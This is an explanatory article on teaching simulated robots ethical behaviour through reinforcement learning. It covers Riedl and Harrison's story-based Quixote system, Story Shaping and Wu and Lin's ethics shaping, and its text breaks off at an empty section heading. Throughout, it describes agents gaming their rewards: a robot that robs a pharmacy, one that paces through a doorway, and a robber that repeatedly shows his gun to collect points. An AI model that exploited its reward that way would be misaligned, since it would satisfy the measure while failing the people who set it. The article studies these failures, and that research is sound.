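# Teaching robots ethical behaviour through reward signals

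## How reward teaches behaviour, and why examples seem a good source of ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how autonomous systems, such as robots and software agents, can come to behave ethically. One branch relies on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. Researchers have used this method to train programs to play computer games at a human level. If the reward rose whenever the agent behaved decently, the same process should produce decent behaviour. Several research groups have tried to build such a reward from examples of human conduct, including stories people write, records of what they do, and demonstrations they give. Many of the robots in this work exist only in simulation.

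### A robot sent for medicine

Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a press release on work by the computer scientists Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, describes a robot that has to pick up a prescription for someone as quickly as possible. It could rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line.

To turn the errand into a learning problem, a designer describes it as a Markov decision process. *Learning from Stories* (Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl) defines this process by five parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in, described by where it stands, whether it holds the medicine and whether it has paid. The actions are what it can do, such as walking, queueing, paying or grabbing. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A reward function gives a number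 for each action in each state. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The reward grades the robot without correcting it. In its teaching notes the Gureckis Lab compares this kind of feedback to a mark on a test, which tells a student how well the test went but not what the right answers were. So the robot has to find good actions by trying them. Its rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and training looks for the policy with the highest return, where the return from time t adds up all the rewards that follow:

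Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ near 1, a distant reward counts almost as much as an immediate one. With γ near 0, hardly anything beyond the next reward matters. Chance also plays a part (the pharmacy may have run out), so one policy can lead to different returns on different days. Training therefore compares policies by their expected return, the average over all the ways the errand could go:

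J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | the robot follows policy π]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Harrison and colleagues search for such a policy with Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates the return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. Each time an action earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, the program corrects the entry:

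Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in square brackets is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to close. The robot usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally takes a random one because otherwise it might never find a better plan.

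Now suppose that the robot loses 1 point for every action, because speed matters, and gains 20 for walking home with the medicine. The numbers are illustrative, but the ordering in the table does not depend much on them.

| Plan | Actions | Return if γ = 1 | Return if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, hand over the prescription, pay, go home | 8 | 12 | 3.9 |
| Push to the front, hand over the prescription, pay, go home | 6 | 14 | 7.1 |
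| Take the medicine and go home | 3 | 17 | 13.5 |

Stealing earns more reward than the honest plan, and discounting widens the gap because the thief collects the 20 points sooner. The robot learns this step by step through Q-learning. If every entry starts at zero, with γ at 1 and α at 0.5, the first walk home with stolen medicine earns 19 points and raises the entry for that walk to 9.5. On the second theft, the entry for taking the medicine off the shelf rises from −0.5 to 4, because that action now leads to a state with an entry of 9.5. Further thefts raise the entries for earlier actions in the same way, back to the first step out of the door. The value of the honest plan also rises, but only to a maximum of 12.

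Riedl and Harrison, quoted in everwas' *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016), describe the same problem: if a robot gets a large reward for obtaining the prescription and a small loss for each action, robbing the pharmacy may be the optimal sequence. The learning works correctly here. The algorithm receives only the number, not the intention behind it, as walkinglabs point out in a tutorial on reward design.

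The obvious repair is to add a penalty for theft. If the penalty deducts 50 points, the return from theft drops to −33, and the best plan is now to push to the front of the queue. A penalty for pushing might then make it worthwhile to invent a medical emergency. Riedl raises similar worries in Science Friday's *How Do You Teach a Robot Right From Wrong?*, where he says that robots "super-optimize" and counts cutting in line and insulting people among the harms to prevent, alongside physical damage.

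### The argument for learning from examples

This endless patching motivates the argument for using examples, which runs roughly as follows. Nobody can list all the rules of decent behaviour, but people display those rules in what they do and in the stories they tell. A program can score how closely an agent's conduct resembles these examples, and reinforcement learning can maximise that score. So reinforcement learning can produce decent conduct without anyone writing the rules down.

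The most widely supported claim is that nobody can list all the rules. Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, calls it intractable to encode by hand a comprehensive set of values for anything as complex as the real world. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, add that even a good list can fail because its terms are ambiguous or its rules conflict. Their example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. "Harm", the key word in the first law, means different things in different settings, and in one story a robot stands motionless while its human colleagues are in danger, because moving either way would bring it closer to breaking one of the laws. The claim is weaker for simple machines. Yale Scientific describes a robot caregiver whose patient refuses medication, and suggests that designers can program the right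 responses directly if the robot's autonomy is limited. A robot that fetches medicine from a single pharmacy might be such a case. The argument for learning from examples therefore applies to robots that will meet situations their designers did not foresee.

Riedl argues that people constantly display the rules of acceptable behaviour. Fables teach values on purpose, and even in stories meant only to entertain, the protagonists act out the values of their culture, so a learner can treat their actions as demonstrations of how to behave. Harrison says in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that teaching values by demonstration or critique would take a great deal of human effort, whereas stories are plentiful.

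But Riedl also explains that stories are a skewed sample, because writers leave out what every reader already knows and write about what is unusual. A news report of a bank robbery contains the details that set it apart from other robberies, so a program that read thousands of such reports could still miss what all robberies have in common. He suggests choosing sources carefully. Researchers can ask a crowd of people for typical accounts of an ordinary event, and children's books already describe visits to the doctor and first days at school.

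This is in tension with what Riedl told Science Friday. Asked how a program would tell heroes from antiheroes, he said that AI is good at picking out the most prevalent signals, and that these tend to be the values a society cherishes. But if stories omit whatever goes without saying, such as paying for one's medicine, then prevalence in stories is a poor guide to what matters. Values may recur across stories even where particular events do not, but the program would then have to extract them from text in which, by Riedl's own account, authors rarely make them explicit.

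The claim about scoring leaves out the most work. A program must match events in the examples to actions the robot can take, then give each match a number. Harrison and colleagues, whose system Quixote builds its reward from stories, write that they know of no definitive technique for choosing those numbers. They give more weight to events that occur in more of the stories. If the pharmacy stories came from careless storytellers, all of whom mentioned the queue but few of whom mentioned paying, queueing might earn 4 points for its three actions and paying half a point for its one. With 1 point deducted per action, the robot would score highest by waiting in line and then leaving without paying.

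There is also a more general doubt about whether any single number can express a goal such as "behave well". Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than affirm or refute it outright. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among three implicit assumptions that the field should relax.

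By comparison, the claim that reinforcement learning can maximise a score is fairly safe, at least in small simulated worlds, where Q-learning can try every action in every state many times. This success is also a reason for concern, because a strong optimiser will learn that paying earns less than it costs, while a weak one might never learn this.

Scoring similarity seems to carry the most risk. Designers can improve a biased set of examples by collecting better ones, and they don't have to attempt the impossible task of listing every rule. But the score substitutes resemblance to the examples for ethical behaviour, and training pushes the robot hardest towards behaviour where the two differ.

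### Where the method can fail

It helps to separate three places where the trouble can enter, because they call for different remedies.

A specification failure occurs when the reward function, as written, makes the wrong conduct optimal. If the designer rewards speed, for example, the robot robs the pharmacy, and more training makes it steal more reliably. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* contains an open challenge: readers may propose any reward function for an AI whose overall goal is to support human well-being, and the reply will be a way to game it. The challenge doesn't prove that every such function can be gamed, but the fines for theft and queue-jumping suggest why someone would be confident enough to make it.

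A proxy failure, which researchers usually call reward hacking, occurs when the designer rewards a measurable stand-in for good conduct and the agent raises its score without behaving well. Harrison and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns points for entering a building because a story mentions doing so. Unless the program tracks progress through the story, the robot may walk in and out of the door forever.

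A generalisation failure occurs when an agent behaves well in training but badly in a situation unlike any it trained on. For example, a robot that learned to queue among healthy customers keeps its place in line when the person in front collapses. If the robot is competently pursuing a goal that coincided with the right one during training, such as "stay behind the person ahead", the failure is goal misgeneralisation. *Reward Function Design*, an introductory essay, distinguishes this problem from specification gaming, its term for exploiting a reward function as literally specified.

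The line between specification and proxy failures is blurred, since someone has to specify the proxy too. They differ in what the designer was trying to do. The designer who rewarded speed left ethics out of the reward, while the designer who rewarded similarity to a story tried to include it but chose an imperfect measure. Generalisation failures are easier to tell apart from the other two, at least in principle, by looking at the reward. The thief and the robot in the doorway both score highly while they misbehave, whereas the robot that ignores a collapsed customer might have scored badly if anyone had thought to compute a reward for that situation.

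### Rules from above, learning from below

Researchers in machine ethics had terms for this choice between rules and examples before most of the experiments were done. In a published lecture on what he called machine morality, Wallach (2007) distinguished top-down from bottom-up approaches. Top-down approaches build an ethical theory into the machine, such as utilitarianism or a list of duties like the Ten Commandments. Bottom-up approaches give the machine goals or standards to meet or learn about, but don't use them to specify how it works inside. He thought the top-down theories all faced versions of the frame problem, the difficulty of limiting how much a machine must consider before it acts. To apply even a simple moral rule, a machine may need to know about human psychology, the effects of its actions, and whether it has enough information to decide at all.

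In their book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Colin Allen describe the bottom-up approach in terms very close to reinforcement learning. In a passage quoted in Skills4Good AI's *Teaching Morality to AI Machines*, they describe an environment where an agent explores courses of action and earns rewards for morally praiseworthy behaviour, with childhood development as one model.

Tennant and colleagues place explicit rules and learned behaviour at opposite ends of a continuum. Explicit rules are easy to inspect and regulate, but they miss preferences that people cannot articulate. Learned behaviour adapts to new situations and picks up some of those preferences, but it requires a lot of data and comes with no guarantees, and its known hazards include reward hacking. They put two methods at the learned end: inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour,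 and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models on people's judgements of their answers. They favour hybrids, in which explicit moral principles guide an agent that still learns from experience. Arguably every reward-based method is something of a hybrid, because someone always decides what counts as praiseworthy, though this decision is harder to see in learning from examples, where it is made by choosing the examples.

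The most systematic review of this work is *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024). The reviewers searched seven databases for papers published before 4 January 2024 that combined "reinforcement learning" with a phrase such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment". They found 605 candidates and narrowed them to 62, although a figure caption gives 48. They acknowledge that the search is unlikely to be exhaustive. The number of papers rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023. Of the papers they sorted by which component the researchers altered, 22 changed the reward function and 8 changed the policy, with a few counted under both, so researchers usually add ethics through the reward.

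Most of the algorithms the reviewers surveyed come with no explicit statement of who decides right and wrong, and the reviewers warn of "anecdotal ethics", methods built around the moral sensitivities of whoever developed them. Bottom-up learning avoids this only if the examples come from a wider group than the developers. The reviewers also found that research teams rarely share test environments. Researchers mostly compare their ethical agent with one that has no ethics, so a report that a method works usually means that it beat an agent of that kind.

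## A simulated robot rewarded for following stories

Riedl and Harrison built Quixote to keep the pharmacy robot from stealing. Someone who wants the robot to run an errand supplies stories about people doing that errand, and the program turns the stories into a reward function. Harrison and colleagues also chose stories because almost anyone can tell one. Most people can't program, and teaching a robot by demonstration often means physically acting out the whole task, which can be hard for someone elderly or disabled.

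A story gives looser guidance than a demonstration. The storyteller doesn't know the layout of the robot's world or the actions available in it, and leaves out steps that seem obvious. Different storytellers may also tell events in different orders. Harrison and colleagues therefore use the stories to define a range of acceptable conduct, and the robot doesn't have to reproduce any one of them. It takes whatever course earns the most reward, which the designers hope will fall within that range.

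### From stories to a reward

The process begins with a set of stories about the same event. For one test, set during a bank robbery, Harrison and colleagues used 60 stories that Riedl and others had gathered for an earlier project through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers described how they thought a robbery would go, in simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. They had two named characters to work with, John the robber and Sally the bank teller.

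Workers often describe the same event in different words. One might write that John showed Sally his gun, and another that John pointed a pistol at the teller. The program groups sentences with similar meanings into clusters, treats each cluster as one event, and discards any sentence that fits no cluster. It then compares the stories to find which events come before others and which never occur together.

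The result is a plot graph. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, define it as a set of events, a set of event pairs in which one must precede the other, and a set of event pairs that cannot occur in the same story. Some events may be optional. The program can use the graph to generate every story that obeys these constraints, including many that nobody told. The 60 robbery stories yielded about 350,000 plots, most of them small reorderings of one another.

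The program next arranges the plots in a trajectory tree. It follows each plot down from the root, reusing a node where an earlier plot has the same event at that point and adding a new node where none does. Suppose there are only two plots:

- leave the house, go to the bank, withdraw money, go to the pharmacy, buy weak drugs, go home
- leave the house, go to the bank, withdraw money, go to the doctor, get a prescription, go to the pharmacy, buy strong drugs, go home

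They share three nodes and then split, so the tree holds their fourteen events in eleven nodes. "Go to the pharmacy" appears on both branches as separate nodes, because each node represents everything that has happened up to that point.

The events still exist only as words, and the robot needs to know which of its actions they refer to. A designer can pair them by hand. To do it automatically, Harrison and colleagues give every action a short label in English and use word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers (a vector) so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. Adding up the word vectors gives one vector for each sentence and one for each action label. The similarity between an event E, made up of n sentences, and an action A is the average

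sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A)

where e runs over the sentences in the event. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. If the similarity exceeds a threshold that the designer sets, the action counts as a way of performing the event. If no action passes the threshold, the program deletes the event from every plot.

Finally, the program assigns rewards. When the robot performs an action that matches one of the next events in the tree, it earns points and moves to that node. For any other action, it loses 1 point. The designer picks a base reward, which was 10 in the pharmacy test and 2 in the bank test. The program multiplied this base by the share of stories containing the event in the pharmacy test, and by the similarity between the event and the action in the bank test. Q-learning then searches for the policy with the highest return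 and fills in the steps the storytellers skipped, such as the walk from the bank to the pharmacy.

### Why the robot's place in the story belongs to its state

The previous section mentioned a robot that walks in and out of a doorway for ever because a story mentions going in. Suppose the robot gains 10 points for entering the pharmacy and loses 1 for leaving. Each round trip nets 9 points, so without discounting the total grows without limit and eventually exceeds that of any errand that ends. Discounting makes the total finite, but pacing can still score higher than an errand. With γ at 0.9, pacing for ever is worth (10 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 48 points. An errand of seven story events, each earning 10 points after two walking steps that lose 1 point each, is worth about 20.

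Rewarding only the first entry would require the state to include where the robot has already been, because the reward depends only on the present state and action. The state so far leaves this out, so a robot outside the pharmacy for the first time and a robot that has just stepped out would be in the same state. The Q-learning table would hold a single value for both, and that value would drift between the 10 points earned in one case and the 1 point lost in the other.

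Harrison and colleagues solve this by making the current node of the tree part of the state. On the first visit, "enter the pharmacy" is one of the next events, so the robot earns the reward and moves to a new node. There the next event might be "buy strong drugs", so leaving the pharmacy and going back in only loses 2 points. Including the node also helps when an event early in a story can determine what is proper much later. A robot on the branch with the prescription is at a different node, and so in a different state, from one that skipped the doctor.

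Tracking the robot's place in the tree as well as its physical situation makes the learning problem larger. If the robot could be in 100 physical situations and the tree had 827 nodes, Q-learning might have to cover 82,700 combinations. Harrison and colleagues accept this because the training happens in advance and has to run only once for each environment.

### Pharmacy World

Pharmacy World, the first test, is a grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The robot has to bring home drugs, preferably strong ones. Weak drugs require only money, while strong drugs also require a prescription, which the robot can get by being examined at the clinic or doctor's office. An examination fails a quarter of the time. The robot can get money and drugs properly, by asking the teller or pharmacist first, or it can take them without asking. Harrison and Riedl included the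 weak drugs so that a robot without a prescription would still have an honest way to finish.

The researchers produced the stories themselves instead of collecting them from a crowd. Harrison and colleagues describe 213 manually authored stories, and Harrison and Riedl explain that they drew a plot graph by hand and used it to generate the stories, which produced a tree of 827 nodes. They also paired the events with actions by hand. The experiment therefore tests only the last part of the process, whether a reward from a clean tree can steer a robot away from theft.

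Over 200,000 practice runs, in which its actions were mostly random at first and became steadily less so, the robot learned to go to the clinic, then to the bank to ask for and withdraw money, then to the pharmacy to buy the strong drugs, and then home. If the clinic's examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. All three sequences match stories in the tree. Assuming that the two examinations succeed or fail independently, the sequences would occur about 75, 19 and 6 per cent of the time.

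Harrison and colleagues then asked 83 people to watch pairs of replays and say which agent behaved more like a human. One agent in each pair was the Quixote agent. The other was either a baseline agent, rewarded only for bringing home either drug, or a "human" agent, which copied what the majority of three human players had done in the same world. The participants gave 199 judgements.

| Examinations | Compared with | Quixote more humanlike | Other more humanlike | Equal |
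|---|---|---|---|---|
| None fails | Baseline | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| First fails | Baseline | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Both fail | Baseline | 23 | 8 | 3 |
| None fails | Human | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| First fails | Human | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Both fail | Human | 8 | 20 | 5 |

Quixote won 74 of 108 comparisons against the baseline. It won 14 of 91 against the human agent and lost 42, with the rest tied. The judgements are noisy. When no examination failed, the Quixote and human agents acted identically, yet 12 of 33 responses named one of them as more humanlike. Small differences are therefore weak evidence, but the lead over the baseline is too large for this kind of noise to explain.

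The Quixote agent lost to the human agent because of the order in which it did its errands. When the clinic turned them away, the human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, whereas the Quixote agent stopped at the bank on its way to the doctor because this saved steps. Harrison and colleagues suggest that people prefer to finish one task before starting another, and that a rule to this effect would make the agent more convincing. The detour was ethically acceptable, but it counted against the agent because participants were judging how human the behaviour looked rather than whether it was right. Stealing might also have scored well if it had looked human enough.

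### Deleting one event

Real storytellers will mention things the robot can't do, and an automatic matcher will miss some of the things it can do. To imitate this, Harrison and colleagues deleted single events from the tree, retrained the robot on what was left, and checked whether its behaviour still fell within the original set of acceptable stories. It did for most events, but the robot stole when the deleted event was Withdraw Money, Buy Strong Drugs or Buy Weak Drugs.

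A small sum shows why. Let b be the reward for the purchase itself and t the reward for picking the drugs up without asking. Before it can buy, the robot has to ask the pharmacist, which costs 1 point. Taking needs no preparation. Without discounting, buying therefore brings b − 1 and taking brings t, and the robot buys only if

b − 1 > t, that is, b − t > 1.

For the robot to buy the drugs, the reward for buying has to exceed the reward for taking them by more than the penalty for the extra step. The intact tree easily meets this condition. If every story contains the purchase, b is 10, while taking the drugs matches no event and loses the usual 1 point. The real margin is wider, since a robot that steals also fails to advance in the tree and misses the rewards for later events. Once the purchase is removed from the tree, buying and taking each lose 1 point, so taking the drugs, which requires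 fewer steps, scores higher.

| How the program treats "buy strong drugs" | b | t | Return from buying | Return from taking | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches it to purchasing only | 10 | −1 | 9 | −1 | buys |
| Deletes it | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | steals |
| Matches it to both actions, with equal rewards | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | steals |
| Matches it to both, with similarities 0.9 and 0.75 | 9 | 7.5 | 8 | 7.5 | buys |
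| Matches it to both, with similarities 0.9 and 0.85 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | steals |

The similarities in the table are invented, but the rows with two matches reflect another problem that Harrison and colleagues ran into. When they used word vectors to match events to actions, the event Buy Strong Drugs matched both "purchase strong drugs" and "pick up strong drugs". Many double matches were harmless. For example, Go To Pharmacy matched both going inside and going outside, but the robot can never do both at the same moment, so the learned policy didn't change. The double match for buying did matter, because picking up the drugs was theft and was quicker than purchasing them. The robot stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step. To make it high enough, Harrison and colleagues suggest weighting each reward by the confidence of the match.

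The inequality also shows how easily that remedy can fail. With a base reward B, the robot buys only if B times the gap between the two similarities is greater than 1. For a base of 10, the gap must exceed 0.1, and if only half the stories mention the purchase, so that the program halves its reward, the gap must exceed 0.2. Raising B works if purchasing has the higher similarity, but if the word vectors put "pick up" closer to "buy", a larger B makes theft more attractive. Raising B also doesn't help when an event has been deleted. Whether the robot buys or steals can therefore depend on how similar two phrases are in the text that word2vec learned from.

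The underlying problem is that the reward contains no penalty for stealing as such. In Pharmacy World, theft loses the robot 1 point, the same as a step to the left, although Georgia Tech describes the reward signal as reinforcing some behaviours and punishing others. The robot refrains from stealing only while something else earns more reward. This is a proxy failure, because progress through a story stopped tracking good conduct as soon as one event was missing.

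### Robbery World

Harrison and colleagues tested automatic matching more fully in Robbery World, a simulated bank, using the 60 crowdsourced stories. The simulation has three characters (John, Sally and the police) and 97 possible actions, such as showing a gun, opening the cash register or pressing the alarm. A single policy chooses every character's actions. The scene ends when John leaves with the money, is arrested or dies.

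Harrison and colleagues first tried two simple rewards that did not use stories. A reward for reaching any ending taught the police to arrive at once and arrest John before he had taken anything. A reward for John escaping with the money taught him to walk in, open the register, take the cash and leave without speaking to anyone. They then trained with story rewards, once matching events to actions by hand and three times matching them automatically at different thresholds. A policy passed their consistency test if its best sequence of actions corresponded to one of the plots used for training.

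Both simple rewards failed the test. The early arrest skips the events that lead up to it, and in every crowdsourced story John interacts with Sally or the police. All four story-trained policies passed.

| Matching threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Follows a plot, but the police play no part |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much like the policy from hand-matched events |
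| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Follows a plot on paper, with John showing Sally his gun for many different events |

With a high threshold the program drops events from the story, and with a low one it accepts false matches. The pharmacy tests had shown that either error can lead to theft. At 0.8 the program found no match for anything the police do, so the police disappeared from the story. At 0.7 it missed Sally taking the money from the register and the arrival of the police, but both still happened because Q-learning assigned them value even without a reward of their own. At 0.6 it paired events with unrelated actions. No action in Robbery World corresponds to "John sees Sally", for example, but the program accepted any action that passed the threshold. John ended up collecting rewards for one event after another by displaying his gun.

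Harrison and colleagues admit that most people would find this behaviour unnatural, although it counts as consistent. The test could hardly have caught it, because the same matches decide both which actions earn a reward and which count as performing a plot. An error in the matching therefore affects the behaviour and the test in the same way. All four policies passed, which shows that Q-learning managed to follow the tree but is little evidence that the characters did what the stories describe.

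The behaviour to be imitated was an armed robbery. In Harrison and colleagues' sample story, John shows Sally his gun, demands the money and leaves with it before the police catch him. Judged by consistency with the stories, threatening a bank teller is better than quietly emptying the register, because the storytellers described a threat. That is fine in a study of virtual characters, who may have to play villains. But it shows that following stories is different from behaving ethically, although the two coincide in Pharmacy World, where every story is about an honest customer. Quixote makes an agent follow its stories, so people have to make sure that the stories show good conduct.

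### Believable agents and human values

In their technical papers, Harrison and colleagues set out to build believable agents. They open the Robbery World paper with video games, whose enemies, companions and bystanders should behave plausibly. Quixote did fairly well by that standard. When given a clean tree, it produced behaviour that people found clearly more humanlike than the behaviour produced by a simple reward.

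Georgia Tech presented the same system as a way to align a robot's goals with human values. In its press release, Riedl says he and Harrison believe that story comprehension in robots "can eliminate psychotic-appearing behavior" and reinforce choices that don't harm people. He also calls the technique a primitive first step towards general moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose. But in their paper on human values, quoted in Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil*, he and Harrison warn that extreme circumstances may still produce "psychotic-appearing behavior".

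Some of the larger claims don't fit the experiments. According to Georgia Tech, the robot earns a reward for waiting patiently in line, but the plot graph behind the 213 stories has no event for queueing. Georgia Tech's press release also says that Quixote learns to act like the protagonist of a story rather than the antagonist, but nothing in the algorithm identifies a protagonist. The algorithm rewards the next event, whoever performs it, and the central character in Robbery World was the robber.

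Riedl argues that stories carry the tacit values of a culture. He told WABE that a program that understood stories could work backwards to the writers' values and so absorb the morals of a society. In his essay on narrative intelligence, he adds that stories have an advantage over demonstrations because a writer can state what a character is thinking, which an observer of behaviour never sees.

This is a good argument for stories as a source of values, and the robbery stories support it. The sample story ends with John's arrest and conviction, from which a human reader learns that robbery is wrong and that the law punishes it. But Quixote extracts a sequence of events and assigns points to each, so showing the gun and making the arrest both count as progress. Robbery World has no action for a conviction, and setting the threshold at 0.8 removed the police as well. The policy still passed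 as consistent, even though the part of the story that conveys the moral was missing.

Riedl concedes much of this. He expects that computers will need near-human comprehension to learn values from stories. Clustering sentences and comparing sums of word vectors falls far short of that. His defence therefore applies to a future system that understands what it reads. Quixote supports that defence only as what he calls a proof of concept, in which machine learning turns a set of simple stories into behaviour.

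Riedl told Vice that he was very uncomfortable with curating the stories, because a curator claims to know better than the whole of society what is right. He would include everything a culture has written, from the Bible to fantasy, and let the program find the average behaviour. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist, also told Vice that he saw no way to avoid filtering, and he called the choice of stories a political question. The experiments support Moreno's view. Pharmacy World worked because its designers wrote a plot graph in which nobody steals, which is about as strict as curation can get. No test of Quixote tried Riedl's alternative, and the robbery stories suggest what might happen if a program averaged over crime fiction without understanding its point.

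*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) raises a different objection, that stories may lack the detail needed for sophisticated behaviour such as driving a car. Reinforcement learning does fill the gaps, as Harrison and colleagues could answer, but the only reward between story events is the loss of 1 point per action. The robot therefore does whatever is fastest, like the robot that robbed the pharmacy. This hardly matters on an empty grid, where the robot only walks between events. For a car, almost everything that separates considerate from dangerous driving happens between events such as "John left home" and "John arrived at work".

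### One story in place of hundreds

*Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) later used stories to train a model to classify conduct as normal or not, and language models now learn from stories directly as text. The closest successor to Quixote is *Story Shaping* (2023), which also comes from Riedl's institution. In it, Peng, Cui and colleagues used a single story instead of a collection and tested the method in text games, where the player reads descriptions of a scene and types commands.

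Their program first converts the story into a knowledge graph, a set of facts in the form of subject, relation and object. "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (you, drink, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). While the agent plays, a language model answers questions such as "Where am I?" and "What am I carrying?" about what the agent reads, and the answers build up a matching graph of the game world. The agent earns a bonus whenever it adds a fact that also appears in the story's graph. At each step its reward is

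r′ = r + a·nρ + b·x

where r is the reward from the game itself, n is the number of newly matched facts, ρ is the bonus for each, x is a further bonus for exploring, and a and b set the relative weights. This is reward shaping, since the story adds to a task reward that the agent already has.

The graph drops the order of events, so the agent works out by trial and error what has to come first. The method also needs no tree to prevent loops, because only new facts earn the story bonus within a round of the game, so making a second cup of coffee adds nothing. If the story mentions coffee and the game has none, the agent doesn't receive that bonus. Peng and colleagues tested whether agents could cope with such mismatches by using stories from ChatGPT, which had no information about the game worlds beyond a description of the opening scene. The agents still completed every game.

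The researchers compared agents rewarded for following stories with otherwise identical agents that received only the game's reward. The games covered getting ready for work, buying clothes and seeing a doctor. Thirty people also read pairs of transcripts and chose the one in each pair that showed more common sense and awareness of social norms.

| Game | Steps to win, shaped and plain | Story score, shaped and plain | Readers preferring shaped and plain |
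|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for work | 16.30 and 7.25 | 3.90 and 0.40 (of 4) | 64% and 9% |
| Buying clothes | 12.35 and 6.30 | 3.70 and 0.90 (of 4) | 67% and 8% |
| Seeing a doctor | 19.15 and 14.30 | 6.70 and 0.70 (of 8) | 54% and 23% |

The two kinds of agent won equally often, but the shaped agents took longer because they showered and had breakfast before work. Peng and colleagues present the story score as a measure of common sense, but the score is the total bonus the shaped agents were trained to collect, so they were almost guaranteed to score higher. The readers' judgments are better evidence, but there were few readers. The percentages fit 7 people out of 11, 8 out of 12 and 7 out of 13, and the result for the doctor's visit was not statistically significant.

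None of these results repeats the hard test of Pharmacy World. In the sample transcripts of the shopping game, the agent without a story also pays the staff before it takes the clothes. Story Shaping taught its agent to examine the clothes and try them on first, as people do when they shop.

Peng and colleagues also trained agents for a fantasy game on stories about a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a bum, then asked 29 people which agent in a pair had a given character. They chose correctly between 58 and 73 per cent of the time, and their other answers were either the wrong agent or "can't tell". They recognised the thug most often.

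## An agent rewarded for acting as most people do

Yueh-Hua Wu and Shou-De Lin of National Taiwan University propose a method called ethics shaping in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The method uses records of what people actually do, rather than stories about how they might run an errand. The designer writes an ordinary reward for the task, such as fetching milk, and leaves ethics out of it. A program then compares the agent's choices with recorded human choices and adds a bonus or penalty where the two differ sharply.

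The people in the records do not have to be doing the agent's task. To teach a supermarket robot by demonstration, someone would have to record many people shopping in a supermarket. It is much easier to record people walking around a shopping district for their own reasons. Wu and Lin assume that most people normally behave ethically whatever they are trying to achieve, so these records should still show them helping a lost child.

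### From records to a bonus

Each record pairs a state with the action someone took in it. For each state, the program counts how often people took each action and subtracts the average count. The result, Δ(s, a), is positive for popular actions and negative for unpopular ones. The human policy is then

P_H(a|s) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s, j) over all other actions j)

where C is the confidence placed in each recorded choice, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Wu and Lin set C at 0.95. Because the Δ values in a state add up to zero, the formula then simplifies to 19^Δ(s, a).

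The formula greatly exaggerates majorities. If six people out of ten turn left and four turn right, the Δ values are 1 and −1, which makes left 19², or 361, times as probable as right and gives it a probability of 99.7 per cent. A split of 501 to 499 gives the same result. The formula assumes that each state has one best action and treats every record as evidence about which action that is. P_H therefore estimates how likely an action is to be best, not how often people take it.

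The agent's own policy, P_Q, comes from its table of Q-values. An action's probability is proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/T), where a low temperature T concentrates the choice on the highest entry. The program measures the distance between the two policies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(s) = Σ P_Q(a|s) ln[P_Q(a|s) / P_H(a|s)]

The sum runs over the actions available in state s. D is 0 when the policies agree and grows large when the agent often takes actions that are very unlikely under the human policy. Suppose the agent walks over a baby with probability 0.9 and around it with probability 0.1, while the human policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. Then D is 0.9 ln 18 + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95), or about 2.4.

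The agent receives R(s, a) + H(s, a), where R is the task reward and H is the ethical addition:

- H = −cₙD(s) if P_Q(a|s) > P_H(a|s) and P_H(a|s) < τₙ
- H = +cₚD(s) if P_Q(a|s) < P_H(a|s) and P_H(a|s) > τₚ
- H = 0 otherwise

The threshold τₙ is close to 0, so the penalty applies to actions that people almost never take, such as pushing into a queue. The threshold τₚ is high, so the bonus applies to actions that people nearly always take and the agent neglects, such as stopping for someone badly hurt. The weights cₙ and cₚ set the sizes of the penalty and the bonus.

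The penalty in H grows with the number of records for a state, not with how wrong the action is. In a state with two actions, if the agent almost always takes the one that nobody in the records took, D is about 2.9 times the number of records. Ten records give a penalty of about 29cₙ and a hundred give about 294cₙ. The agent could therefore be penalised more for walking on the grass in a busy park than for knocking someone over in a quiet street.

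### Milk, cats and stranded pedestrians

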